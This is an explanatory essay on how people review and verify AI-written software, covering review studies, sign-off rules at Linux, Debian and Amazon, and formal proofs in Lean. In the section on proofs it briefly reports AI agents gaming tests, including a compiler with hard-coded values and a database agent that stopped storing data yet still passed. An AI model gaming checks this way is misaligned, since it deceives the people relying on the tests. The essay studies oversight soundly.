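# Human review of AI-written software and how reviewers keep their skill

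## How software is checked and what changes when AI writes it

In code review, someone or something other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before it joins the project's shared code. Software teams have relied on code review for decades, together with tests and, in a few fields, machine-checked proofs. These practices developed when people wrote the code. AI agents, language models that can edit files, run programs and try again until they reach a goal, now write much of the code that teams release, and they write it faster than people can read it. This raises the question of whether checking must still end with a person who confirms that the software does what people wanted and, if so, how people can keep the skill to confirm it once they seldom write code themselves.

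### From request to running software

Work on a program usually begins with a request, such as a bug report or a customer's wish for a new feature. A developer, or now an agent, edits a private copy of the code. The set of edits is called a *change*. Many tools call it a pull request because its author asks the project to pull the edits in.

In Google's published account of its review process, the author then uploads a snapshot of the change with a description, and the review tool displays the lines that differ from the shared code. Automated checks may post comments first. One or more reviewers then comment on particular lines and the author uploads a revision, repeating this cycle as often as needed. Once a reviewer is satisfied and marks the change "looks good to me", the author may merge it into the shared code.

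Google requires three kinds of approval for a code change. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the code belongs there. Someone trained in the programming language's conventions confirms that the code follows them. Often one person gives all three approvals, and an author who owns the code and has the language training needs only the first. Many companies require less. Automated systems build and test the code during review, and after the merge the team releases the program and monitors how it behaves in use.

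### What each check compares with what

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected output. Testers use the term *test oracle* for whatever decides whether the output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts oracles by source. Some come from a formal statement of what the program should do. Others come from existing material, such as the previous version of the program, whose outputs the new version should reproduce. A few need almost no knowledge of the program's purpose, because a crash, for example, is a fault in nearly any program. When none of these is adequate, a person judges the output.

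A *specification* states what a program should do, precisely enough to check the program against it. In *formal verification*, a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) compares this method with tests and runtime checks. Tests cover finitely many inputs. Runtime checks are built into the program and examine each execution in use, so they catch an error only when it happens. Proofs cover all possible inputs, but they need richer specifications and heavier tools.

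Human reviewers compare code with their own understanding of its purpose. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 reviews from their own work queues, on changes ranging from 2 to 34,520 lines. The reviewers built a mental model of each change and compared it with the solution they had expected and the one they would have considered ideal. Because much of that understanding exists only in the reviewer's head, review is hard to automate or audit. The same understanding lets a reviewer notice that a program does the wrong thing when no test or specification mentions the matter.

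### One request, two programs

Lahiri shows the difficulty with a small request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. The example comes from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems for testing code-writing models. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) had already used it to make a similar point.

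Take the list [1,2,3,2,4]. One reader keeps a single copy of each number and gets [1,2,3,4]. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and gets [1,3,4]. The English allows both. A language model will typically answer with this Python program:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The inner call builds a table with one entry for each distinct number, in order of first appearance. When it reaches the second 2, it finds an existing entry and adds nothing. Turning the table back into a list gives [1,2,3,4]. The program is correct for every list if the user wanted one copy of each number. If the user wanted to remove every number that repeats, the result is wrong whenever the list contains a repeat. A test on a list without repeats, such as [1,2,3], would pass under either reading, so it would not show whether the program does what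 the user wanted.

For the user who wanted [1,3,4], Lahiri gives two lines to this effect, which separate the readings:

```python
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
assert all(n in result for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. The program above returned a 2, which occurs twice in the original, so the check fails. The list [1,3,4] passes. The second line requires every number that occurs exactly once in the original to appear in the result. Without it, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

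*Intent* is what the people who want the software want it to do, including what they have not written down. Here, the user wants both 2s removed but has not said so. The two lines form a *postcondition*, a checkable statement of what must be true of a function's result when it finishes. They are also a small specification, and they can serve as a test oracle for any list, while the expected output [1,3,4] works for only one.

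A postcondition can fail to capture the intent. Endres and colleagues point out that "true" is a correct postcondition for every program but is useless, because it never rejects anything. Lahiri therefore asks that a specification be both *sound*, meaning that it rejects no correct program, and *complete*, meaning that it rejects every incorrect one. (Barr and colleagues use the two words the other way round.) Even Lahiri's two lines are incomplete, because they would accept [4,3,1,1], which is out of order and repeats the 1. GPT-4's postcondition for the other reading, which Endres and colleagues print, is weaker still. It compares only how many distinct values the two lists contain, so a program that returned [1,2,3,2,4] unchanged would satisfy it.

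Even if a verifier proved that the dictionary program keeps exactly one copy of each number, the user who wanted [1,3,4] would still have the wrong program. A human developer might have asked which result the user wanted.

### What review was for before AI

Formal review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM described code inspections, a staged process based on meetings and line-by-line reading. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) estimates that this process took up to three percent of a project's total effort. Most teams later moved to the lighter, tool-based review that Google describes.

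Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, years before AI agents wrote code there, and 44 percent ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing code. They also sorted 570 comments from actual reviews. Only 14 percent concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, and just five comments concerned security, while 29 percent suggested improvements such as clearer or tidier code. Finding defects was thus a smaller part of review than the programmers believed, though a count of comments doesn't measure how serious the defects were, and catching one serious bug may justify many dull reviews.

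Much of the rest was shared knowledge. Reviewers learned what colleagues were building, newcomers learned how the team wrote code, and a second person learned parts of the program that only one expert had understood. Google puts more weight on whether other engineers can understand a change than on whether it is correct. It also keeps each review as a record, so engineers can later find out when and why a pattern entered the code.

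Review also established who was responsible for the code. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes review as a way to distribute responsibility within a team, and notes that tools that take over part of the judging cannot bear responsibility themselves. Google's owner approval distributes responsibility by having a named engineer agree to let the code in.

All of these purposes depended on reviewers understanding why a change was made, which Bacchelli and Bird found to be the hardest part of reviewing. To find out, reviewers read descriptions, ran the code and sent emails. In 20 to 40 percent of cases, they talked to the change's author in person.

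### When no person formed the design

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary review as reconstructing a colleague's intent, and lists what changes when a model wrote the code. The reviewer cannot draw out the model's reasons as they could a colleague's, and any transcript of its reasoning may have been made up afterwards. The model's strengths and weaknesses are uneven and harder to predict than those of a colleague, which a reviewer can learn over time. Changes also tend to be larger and touch more files, and the model presents risky lines as confidently as safe ones.

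Often a person prompted the agent and knows what the change is for, but may know much less about how it works. Storey (2026) argues in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that writing code, even bad code, leaves the writer with at least a partial mental model of it, while a developer who accepts generated code may never form one. She borrows the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that a team holds a "theory of the system", a shared understanding of how the parts work and why. She calls the erosion of that understanding "cognitive debt" and the lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons "intent debt". She gives the example of a student team that stalled in the eighth week of a course because simple changes broke things in unexpected places and no one on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions.

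An experiment produced results consistent with that anecdote. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short Java method by hand and produced another with a chat model. The experimenters then planted errors in both methods and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants found 11 percent more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20 percent faster. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Each task was a single method, and the model was fairly small and had reasoning switched off, so the size of the gap in a large system is still unknown.

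The other change is the volume of code to review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026, putting each question to only part of the sample. Compared with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 56 percent said that keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Sixty percent said they saw oversized changes more often, and 13 percent said less often. Forty-seven percent said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 49 percent said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify their own change. Sixty-two percent agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, which is one of the older purposes of review.

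Descriptions that lacked needed context, however, had become rarer for 47 percent of respondents and more common for only 20 percent, presumably because models make descriptions easy to produce. These figures are the impressions of the 9 percent of invited developers who responded, though they form a consistent picture. Reviewers have more code to read and more text explaining it, but the author is less often able to answer for it. Of the respondents, 71 percent said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent.

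### The chain of checks

Each check on software compares two of four things: the intent, the specification, the code and the running system. Runtime checks and monitoring compare the running system with what the specification or the team expects of it. Proofs compare the code with the specification on every input the specification covers, while tests run the program to compare them on chosen inputs. Someone or something must also compare the specification with the intent, as when the user reads the two lines about duplicates and agrees that both 2s should be removed. In most projects nobody has written a specification, so a traditional reviewer often compares the code directly with the intent.

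Each check takes its standard from an earlier item in the chain and cannot correct an error there. If a specification is wrong, a program correctly proved to meet it will be wrong too. The specification can be checked, and so can that check, but the process has to stop somewhere. One question is whether a person must make the last check, as Lahiri holds for specifications. If so, it also matters whether that person must review every change or only some, and whether they must read the code itself or something shorter in its place.

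Organisations already have opposing policies on human review of code. Newman and colleagues report that the guidelines of OWASP, a software security foundation, and of the Debian operating system project require human review of every change, while the company StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "lights-off" for a software factory in which AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.

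There are three main views on what people should check when AI writes software. The strictest is that a person must understand every change before it ships. The second is that people should approve the specifications and machines should check the code against them. The third, held by Monperrus and like-minded engineers, is that most changes can ship with only AI review, and people should read only high-risk changes and those the agents flag as uncertain.

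## The view that a person must understand every change before it ships

The strictest view requires someone to not only approve a change but also know what it does and why it belongs in the program, well enough to explain it now and repair it later. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) bases this requirement on responsibility. He argues that if nobody can hold a machine to account, "humans need to be able to understand the output of the machine". Others argue from what reviewers know, or from what a team needs when its software breaks. These arguments support somewhat different rules, and not all of them require a person to read every line.

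### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Much of what a program must do is not written down. The people who work with it know which customers depend on an odd report format, or which shortcut the team tried and abandoned. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers what makes AI-written changes harder to approve than human ones. Of the 225 who answered, 158 found them harder. The most common reason, given by 64 of them, was missing context, such as business rules, past decisions and undocumented constraints. "AI usually only sees a small portion of the system," one wrote. The question invited complaints, so the counts reflect what reviewers worry about, not how often those problems occur.

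A second difficulty is that perhaps nobody had a reason for the design. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, discarded the irrelevant and older ones, and used a language model to label passages in a random sample of 3,100. They then built a causal theory, largely by hand, from the labels and the quotations behind them. The theory has 26 factors, such as review load and reviewer skill, and 67 links between them.

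One factor is that design reasons are lost when no human author formed the intent. As one practitioner put it, "you're reconstructing intent", and some of that intent never existed. Suppose an agent writes code that retries a failed payment three times. A colleague might have chosen three because the bank locks the account after a fourth attempt, and could tell the reviewer that, whereas the model may have produced three because similar programs use it. Whoever requested the feature can explain why the program should retry payments, but not why it should stop at three, so the reviewer has to work out whether three is safe.

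According to the theory, this slows reviewers down and reduces their motivation. It also makes them miss more even when they try hard, because they have lost the standard for judging the code. The theory is based on what practitioners wrote, and nobody measured these effects. Agarwal and colleagues warn that language models may have written some of the posts, and that such a collection over-represents early adopters and vendors. They offer the theory as a set of hypotheses to test.

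Even if the hypotheses hold, people can supply unwritten knowledge without reading code. The user who wanted [1,3,4] from the list program could have spotted the mistake by looking at one result, and someone who knows the bank's rule could write it down before the agent starts. The best reply is that people cannot list in advance everything they know. A reviewer may remember the bank's rule only when they see the number three in the code. That is a good reason to show people the details of a change, though a trial run might also remind them of the rule.

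### How reviewers say they treat AI-written changes

The October 2026 survey by Rahman and colleagues, which included the question about difficulty, shows how far working reviewers share the strict view's standards. The researchers recruited 239 respondents from 31 countries through LinkedIn and by emailing developers from open-source projects, some of which had known agent activity. Seventy-eight percent had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. Each respondent answered matched questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

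| Respondents who chose each answer | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often justify approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Their own reasoning through critical cases most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They ask the author or prompter to clarify difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| They run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
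| They rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| They block approval while a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership makes them stop reviewing | 14.6% | 29.3% |

For AI-written changes, reviewers relied less on explanations and more on checks they could do themselves. When they ranked eight review activities by time spent, understanding intent from the description fell by about one place on average, and running the code rose by about one. They used tests more but were less willing to approve a change based on them. These two findings are consistent, because a generated test can pass while repeating the mistake in the code it tests.

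When asked how they check difficult logic in AI-written changes, 50.9 percent of respondents chose an option saying they scrutinize it more strictly than they would in human-written code. The questionnaire offered that option only for AI-written changes, so there is no comparable figure for human-written ones, and the wording may have encouraged people to choose it. A more balanced question, answered on a five-point scale, gives a more reliable result. 61.1 percent said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, 27.6 percent about the same and 11.3 percent less.

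Respondents reported using about three checking methods on average for both AI-written and human-written code. Fewer said they traced the logic in their heads for AI-written changes (46 percent) than for human-written ones (56 percent). Respondents were also describing their own habits, which they may not keep to under pressure. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues told 385 developers that a proposed revision came from either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether the developers accepted the revision. The survey therefore shows that many reviewers want to understand AI-written code for themselves, but not that they manage it or that they catch more faults when they do.

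### Repairing code that nobody understands

One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues wrote, "If it is not understood, it is not owned." In their theory, a reviewer who skims a change never forms a mental model of it. The next change to the same code is harder to review, so the reviewer is likely to skim that one too. The resulting "comprehension debt", which is closely related to Storey's "cognitive debt", makes the program harder to maintain and leaves fewer people able to teach newcomers how it works.

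Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* applies the argument to companies such as StrongDM that forbid human review. The article concedes that agent-written code "may very well be better" than human code, but warns that "when it fails, nobody will know why", and that the people who might have worked it out will have stopped reading code years earlier.

Teams had code they didn't understand long before AI, because authors leave and people forget how old programs work. Agents have also become good at repairs, so a team may be able to get its code fixed without understanding it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, a guide for contributors to the core of the Linux operating system, requires an assistant that finds a bug to write the fix too, on the grounds that an assistant able to find a bug can fix it except in very rare cases.

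Human understanding still matters when agents cannot fix a failure, or when someone must decide what the repaired program should do. A team may seldom need that understanding, but can't easily acquire it in the middle of an outage. Its value depends on how often agents fail at repairs and how much harm those failures do, which neither Agarwal and colleagues nor the Stanford article measures.

### Answering for harm

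Human review has purposes besides finding faults, but its record of finding them is a weak argument for keeping it. In mid-November 2026 Microsoft's cloud office services failed for about a day, and the US aviation regulator halted all departures for over four hours. Roda (2026), in *When nobody checks the work*, reports that nobody has linked either failure to AI, but still argues that the capacity for human review must keep pace with AI. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, also worries about unreviewed AI code, but concedes that people had written, reviewed and tested the failed systems "the old way". At Microsoft, a faulty fix had been in use worldwide for over three months before it caused the outage.

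Software already catches some bugs that human reviewers miss. Cafe Bedouin, in *The Tag They Had to Invent*, reports that Sashiko, an automated reviewer for the Linux kernel, finds 53.6 percent of a set of bugs that had passed human review and later needed fixing. This doesn't show that Sashiko is the better reviewer, because the set contains only bugs that people had missed. Even if a future system found more bugs than any person, the kernel's rules would still require a human signature, because the signature has a purpose other than finding bugs.

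A person who answers for a change explains why it shipped, accepts the consequences if it does harm, and makes sure someone repairs that harm. A model can produce an explanation, but a customer can't sue it and an employer can't discipline it. Ronacher writes, "Non-sentient machines will never be able to carry responsibility." By this argument, a person may be needed even when they don't help find faults.

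The Stanford article discusses who is liable when a security product fails because of an error no person saw. The candidates are the engineers who set up the agents, the company that supplied the model and the company that sold the product. In the article's words, "Existing legal frameworks assume someone, somewhere, looked at the work." A vendor can truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software and other agents tested it, but no industry standard lets the customer judge whether that is good enough. Contracts still carry the same "as is" disclaimers that vendors used when people wrote and reviewed the code.

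That last point also counts against the view. If vendors disclaimed liability even when engineers read every line, reading the code did not make the vendors legally liable. A company can also pay for damage whether or not an employee understood the code. Ronacher compares this with the textile industry, where responsibility for bad cloth passed from the weaver to the factory, which replaced the cloth. Responsibility for software might likewise pass from engineers to companies, though he does not see how that would happen. Replacement is also a poor remedy for some software failures, since a new version of a security product can't undo a theft of data.

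Reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues seem to want more than a named owner for AI-written code. When asked which two items would most help them review a change, 33.9 percent chose a statement of the form "I can explain and maintain this change" for AI-written code, compared with 16.3 percent for human-written code. The shares choosing a named maintenance owner were similar, at 12.6 and 13.8 percent. A company can meet the demand for compensation on its own, but a promise to explain and maintain the code has to come from someone who understands it. That person need not be the one who searches the code most thoroughly for bugs.

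### What sign-off rules demand

The Linux kernel nearly puts the strict view into practice. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) traces the kernel's AI rules to a 2025 meeting of maintainers, the developers who decide what enters each part of the kernel. The maintainers there treated human accountability for every change as non-negotiable.

Under the resulting rules, an AI assistant may not send a contribution or add the "Signed-off-by" line. With that line, a contributor certifies the right to submit the code under the project's licence, but not the code's quality. A separate rule requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds a duty to understand the code, since contributors must "be able to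 defend everything" they submit. A maintainer may ask for a fuller explanation to check that the submitter understands the code, so the rule can be enforced at least in part.

Disclosure of AI use has proved harder to sustain than responsibility for the result. The kernel's guidelines called for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the model. In July 2026 one developer proposed dropping the tag, partly because not everyone used it. Pinchart (2026) pointed out in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that the guidelines would still call for disclosure. Later that month Corbet (2026) circulated a milder patch, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, which would have replaced the model's name with "LLM". He mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags.

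Debian's developers voted for a similar position. Smith (2026), in *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban*, reports that they rejected a ban on AI-written contributions and kept disclosure voluntary, but made contributors accountable for reviewing and testing what they submit. This kind of rule works even if no one knows which tool produced the code.

Companies have tended to require approval for changes, often after something broke. In December 2025, a tool for tracking cloud spending failed in one region of Amazon's cloud service. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI, in a statement the following February, but it also introduced mandatory peer review for access to its live systems.

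Outages then hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site, planned to require a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers both this report and Amazon's denial. Amazon's statement said that reports of new approval requirements were false, that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that one involved an engineer who followed bad advice an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

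Internal documents complicate that account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. It also cites the Financial Times's finding that someone deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from a document before the meeting about the outages. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day reset in which engineers needed two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. Amazon evidently tightened some checks, but it remains disputed whether it ever required senior sign-off specifically for AI-assisted changes.

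None of these accounts of Amazon explains what an approver had to read or understand. In some tools, the approver doesn't have to be a person. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, now lets its Copilot assistant approve changes. A team that wants a person to judge changes will have to require that in its rules.

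### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

A signature from someone who hasn't read the change is a formality. It may be worse than no signature, because colleagues believe someone has checked the code, and the signer takes the blame for a fault they had no real chance to see. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues imagines an engineer with 200 AI-written changes to review in a sprint, which often lasts two weeks, and says such people are "skimming, not reading". Another puts a careful review at 45 minutes. At that rate, 200 changes would take 150 hours, nearly twice the 80 working hours in two weeks.

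Records from public GitHub projects can't show whether anyone understood the changes they approved, and even measuring how many changes were reviewed depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the level for human-written changes. But for 40.1 percent of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent. Agent-written changes therefore look better reviewed than human-written ones if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and worse reviewed if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

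Some practitioners reply that responsibility makes people read more carefully. One argues that authors take more care over what they submit if their team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse. That seems plausible for an engineer with five changes to check, but an engineer with 150 hours of reading and only 80 hours to do it cannot finish, however responsible they feel.

A stronger reply is to accept fewer changes. Ronacher treats review as a queue. If changes arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog grows until the system fails, and allowing a longer queue only delays the failure. When he wrote, the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 changes waiting. The Pi project automatically closes changes from people its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes stops taking contributions for a while. The kernel guidelines instead let maintainers reject a contribution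 without detailed review if its submitter can't defend it. Agents let people produce code with little effort, and the kernel rule returns some of the work of checking that code to the submitter.

A company can also limit how many changes come in, but it then loses some of the speed it bought the agents for. It still needs enough people to read the changes. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, objected that mandatory peer review "requires the very humans Amazon has been laying off". Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Roytburg's figures.

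Another way to reduce delay is to sort changes by risk. Agarwal and colleagues theorize that sending every change to a person adds waiting time, and that reserving human sign-off for important changes can shorten it. Sorting changes this way means giving up the rule that a person must understand *every* change, and it depends on someone or something judging the risk correctly before anyone has read the code. A team that keeps the rule can release software only as fast as its members can understand it. Ronacher accepts this limit, writing that he was the bottleneck before AI and will remain so for as long as he is accountable for the result.

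## The view that people should approve specifications and machines should check the code

Ronacher's limit applies to people who read code. Under the second view, people read a specification instead, which is shorter. Once a person approves it, an AI agent writes the program together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) compares this to using compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. Hardly anyone reads a compiler's output, and he thinks people could stop reading AI-written code in the same way. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof system Lean, and Lahiri make similar arguments, though Lahiri would often accept a weaker check than a proof.

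### Why proofs were rare and why that is changing

Until recently, few projects could afford formal verification. Kleppmann's example is seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers proved it correct. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. According to the project's retrospective, cited by the programmer Adam Langley in *We have proof automation now* (2026), the team spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and implementation. Kleppmann reasons that for most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would, and users bear much of the cost of the bugs.

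Language models have begun to reduce the work that formal verification takes. Slides by Lean's developers describe a proof about the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. With Claude doing the routine parts, the proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) had agents write both the specifications and the proofs for three existing codebases, with almost no human work. The agents produced over 1,200 checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The Move comparison depends on an estimate, and the number of theorems is a poor measure of how much of a program they cover, since some may be nearly as empty as the postcondition "true". The autopilot bugs are better evidence that the work was worth doing.

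Kleppmann argues that proofs suit language models unusually well because a wrong proof does little harm, since the checker rejects it and the agent tries again. Langley adds that once the statement being proved is right, any proof of it will do, so nobody needs to read the proof or find it elegant. He allows that the proof's form can still matter, because teams have to realign their proofs when the code changes and a very complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory.

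De Moura, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, also argues that an agent can fit its code to whatever tests it faces. He cites a C compiler that AI agents built in two weeks for under $20,000, which could compile Linux but contained fixed values included only to pass its tests. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", but that holds only for the property somebody stated. A proof would have stopped the database agent only if the specification had required the data to survive.

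### How much shorter a specification is

A specification can leave out how a program gets its result, which is often most of the code. De Moura suggests that when a specification is still hard to write, a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. To specify a route planner, for instance, a person could approve a few lines that try every possible route and pick the shortest. An agent then writes a planner fast enough to use and proves that it always finds a route of the same length. Lorica sees this as a reason to expect proofs to speed up development, since an agent can optimise aggressively while a checker confirms that the results stay the same.

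Lahiri also writes that one well-chosen *class invariant* can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. A class invariant is a property that must always hold for a data structure, for example that an account's balance equals the sum of its entries.

How much work people save by reviewing the specification instead of the code depends on the program. The rule for a sorted list fits on one line, however complicated the sorting code is. But a payroll system consists largely of deliberate exceptions, and its specification has to include them too.

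### Lahiri's range of specifications

Lahiri describes four kinds of specification, ranging from single tests to special-purpose languages, and suggests that teams choose among them according to how reliable the software has to be. He does not think every program needs a proof. The table shows each kind for the request to remove duplicates, where the user wanted [1,3,4].

| Kind of specification | Example | What a successful check guarantees | Main costs |
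|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4] | The program is right on the inputs tried | Low, and any programming language will do |
| Code contracts, checked at run time | Each number in this result occurs exactly once in this original list | This run kept the contract | The checks slow the program down, and they catch an error only once it happens |
| Logical contracts, checked by proof | The same rule, for every possible list | No input the contract covers can break the rule | A richer specification, a proof, and a language built for verification, such as Dafny or Verus |
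| Special-purpose languages | A full description of the task in a notation made for such tasks | The code that a verified generator produces matches the description | Someone must first build the notation and the generator, which serve only one kind of task |

A team can also combine the kinds. It can try a contract out on a few tests before any code exists, then check it at run time, and later prove that the code meets it in the parts of the program where a failure would be serious.

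Even specifications that need no proof catch some real faults. On Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of bugs from large Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool for inferring such properties had missed. Lahiri also describes a system for proving code correct, VeriStruct, which verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules, including linked lists and hash maps. Most of the research he surveys used benchmark problems, and he lists larger systems among the open challenges.

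### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that in practice a computer has to check it. Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking such proofs. It is also a programming language, so the same file can contain code and proofs about that code.

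Suppose a team has a function that reverses a list and wants to know that reversing twice always gives back the original.

1. A programmer or an agent writes the function in Lean.
2. They state the property as a theorem: for every list *xs*, reverse(reverse(*xs*)) = *xs*. This is the line a person would approve.
3. They write a proof. Tests could never cover every list, but two cases do. The empty list, reversed twice, is still empty. Now suppose the property holds for some list *xs*, and put a new element *x* in front of it. Reversing sends *x* to the end, and reversing again brings it back to the front, followed by *xs* reversed twice, which is *xs* by assumption. Adding elements one at a time to the empty list can produce any list, so the property holds for all of them. While the agent works, Lean displays what remains to prove and which facts are available.
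4. Lean expands the proof into a complete record of every inference, called a *proof term*.
5. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* (no relation to an operating system's kernel) checks the record step by step and accepts or rejects it.
6. Lean's compiler turns the function into a program that a computer can run.

Lean's kernel is a type checker. In many programming languages, a type checker catches errors such as multiplying a number by a name. In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. A false step in a proof produces an expression of the wrong type, which the kernel rejects.

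In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura explains that Lean is a big piece of code, but that anyone relying on a theorem has to trust only the kernel. Even if the editor, the automation and the language model that suggested the proof are all faulty, the worst they should be able to produce is a proof that the kernel rejects. Freer and Subramanian (2026) write in their lecture notes, *Lean*, that this design suits AI because the kernel can check a proof from any source.

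### What a proof takes on trust

A proof's *trusted base* is everything it relies on without proving. For the theorem about reversing lists, that is the kernel and the axioms of Lean's logic. The theorem is about the function as Lean's logic defines it, but the computer runs the compiler's translation of that function. When the team runs the function, it therefore also trusts the compiler, the hardware and the *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory and reads files for every Lean program.

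Programs written in languages other than Lean also need a translator. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used existing tools to translate production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI provers completed the proofs. Because Lean's kernel checks every proof, they write, "AI output cannot compromise soundness". If the kernel is sound, this check protects against a bad proof, but a bad translation would still leave a correct proof about a slightly different program.

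Engineers can shrink the trusted base or exchange parts of it. The slides by Lean's developers describe SampCert, a privacy library used at Amazon. Its code bypasses Lean's compiler and goes through a purpose-built extractor, which the team trusts instead. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about the finished machine code of a Linux program. A compiler bug can't undermine such a proof, because the proof covers whatever the compiler produced. It relies instead on a mathematical model of the processor's instructions, which is hard to write for the common x86 processors.

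No proof can establish that its specification is the one people wanted, as Kleppmann concedes.

### A verified compression library

De Moura's main example is lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean, ran the project as an experiment with Claude, a general-purpose model without special training in proofs. Claude agents first wrote a readable implementation of the format in Lean, which passed zlib's existing tests. Then they stated its key properties as theorems and proved them. The last step, still under way when de Moura wrote in February 2026, was to write a faster version and prove that it matches the readable one.

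The central theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. In symbols, for every string of bytes *d* and every compression level *k*:

```text
if size(d) < 1024 × 1024 × 1024
then decompress(compress(d, k)) = ok(d)
```

Here "ok" means that the decompressor reports success and returns *d*, not an error. The first line limits the theorem to data smaller than one gibibyte, or 1,073,741,824 bytes. Nothing in the compression format requires that limit. De Moura traces it to "fuel", a counter that runs down as a function works and stops it at zero, which gives Lean an easy guarantee that the function will finish. The proof had to show that the fuel never ran out too early, and the agent picked a size for which it could show this. A human engineer, he thinks, would probably have removed the limit. The later slides contain a more flexible theorem in which the user chooses a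 maximum output size *m*:

```text
if size(d) ≤ m
then decompress(compress(d, k), m) = ok(d)
```

Either version is far shorter than the library, and a programmer could read it in a minute. But a short theorem can leave out a lot. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this one, so it doesn't guarantee that the data gets any smaller. It also doesn't guarantee that lean-zip can open files that other programs compressed; the evidence for that is the old test suite. And it covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, so it doesn't cover a damaged or malicious file from a stranger.

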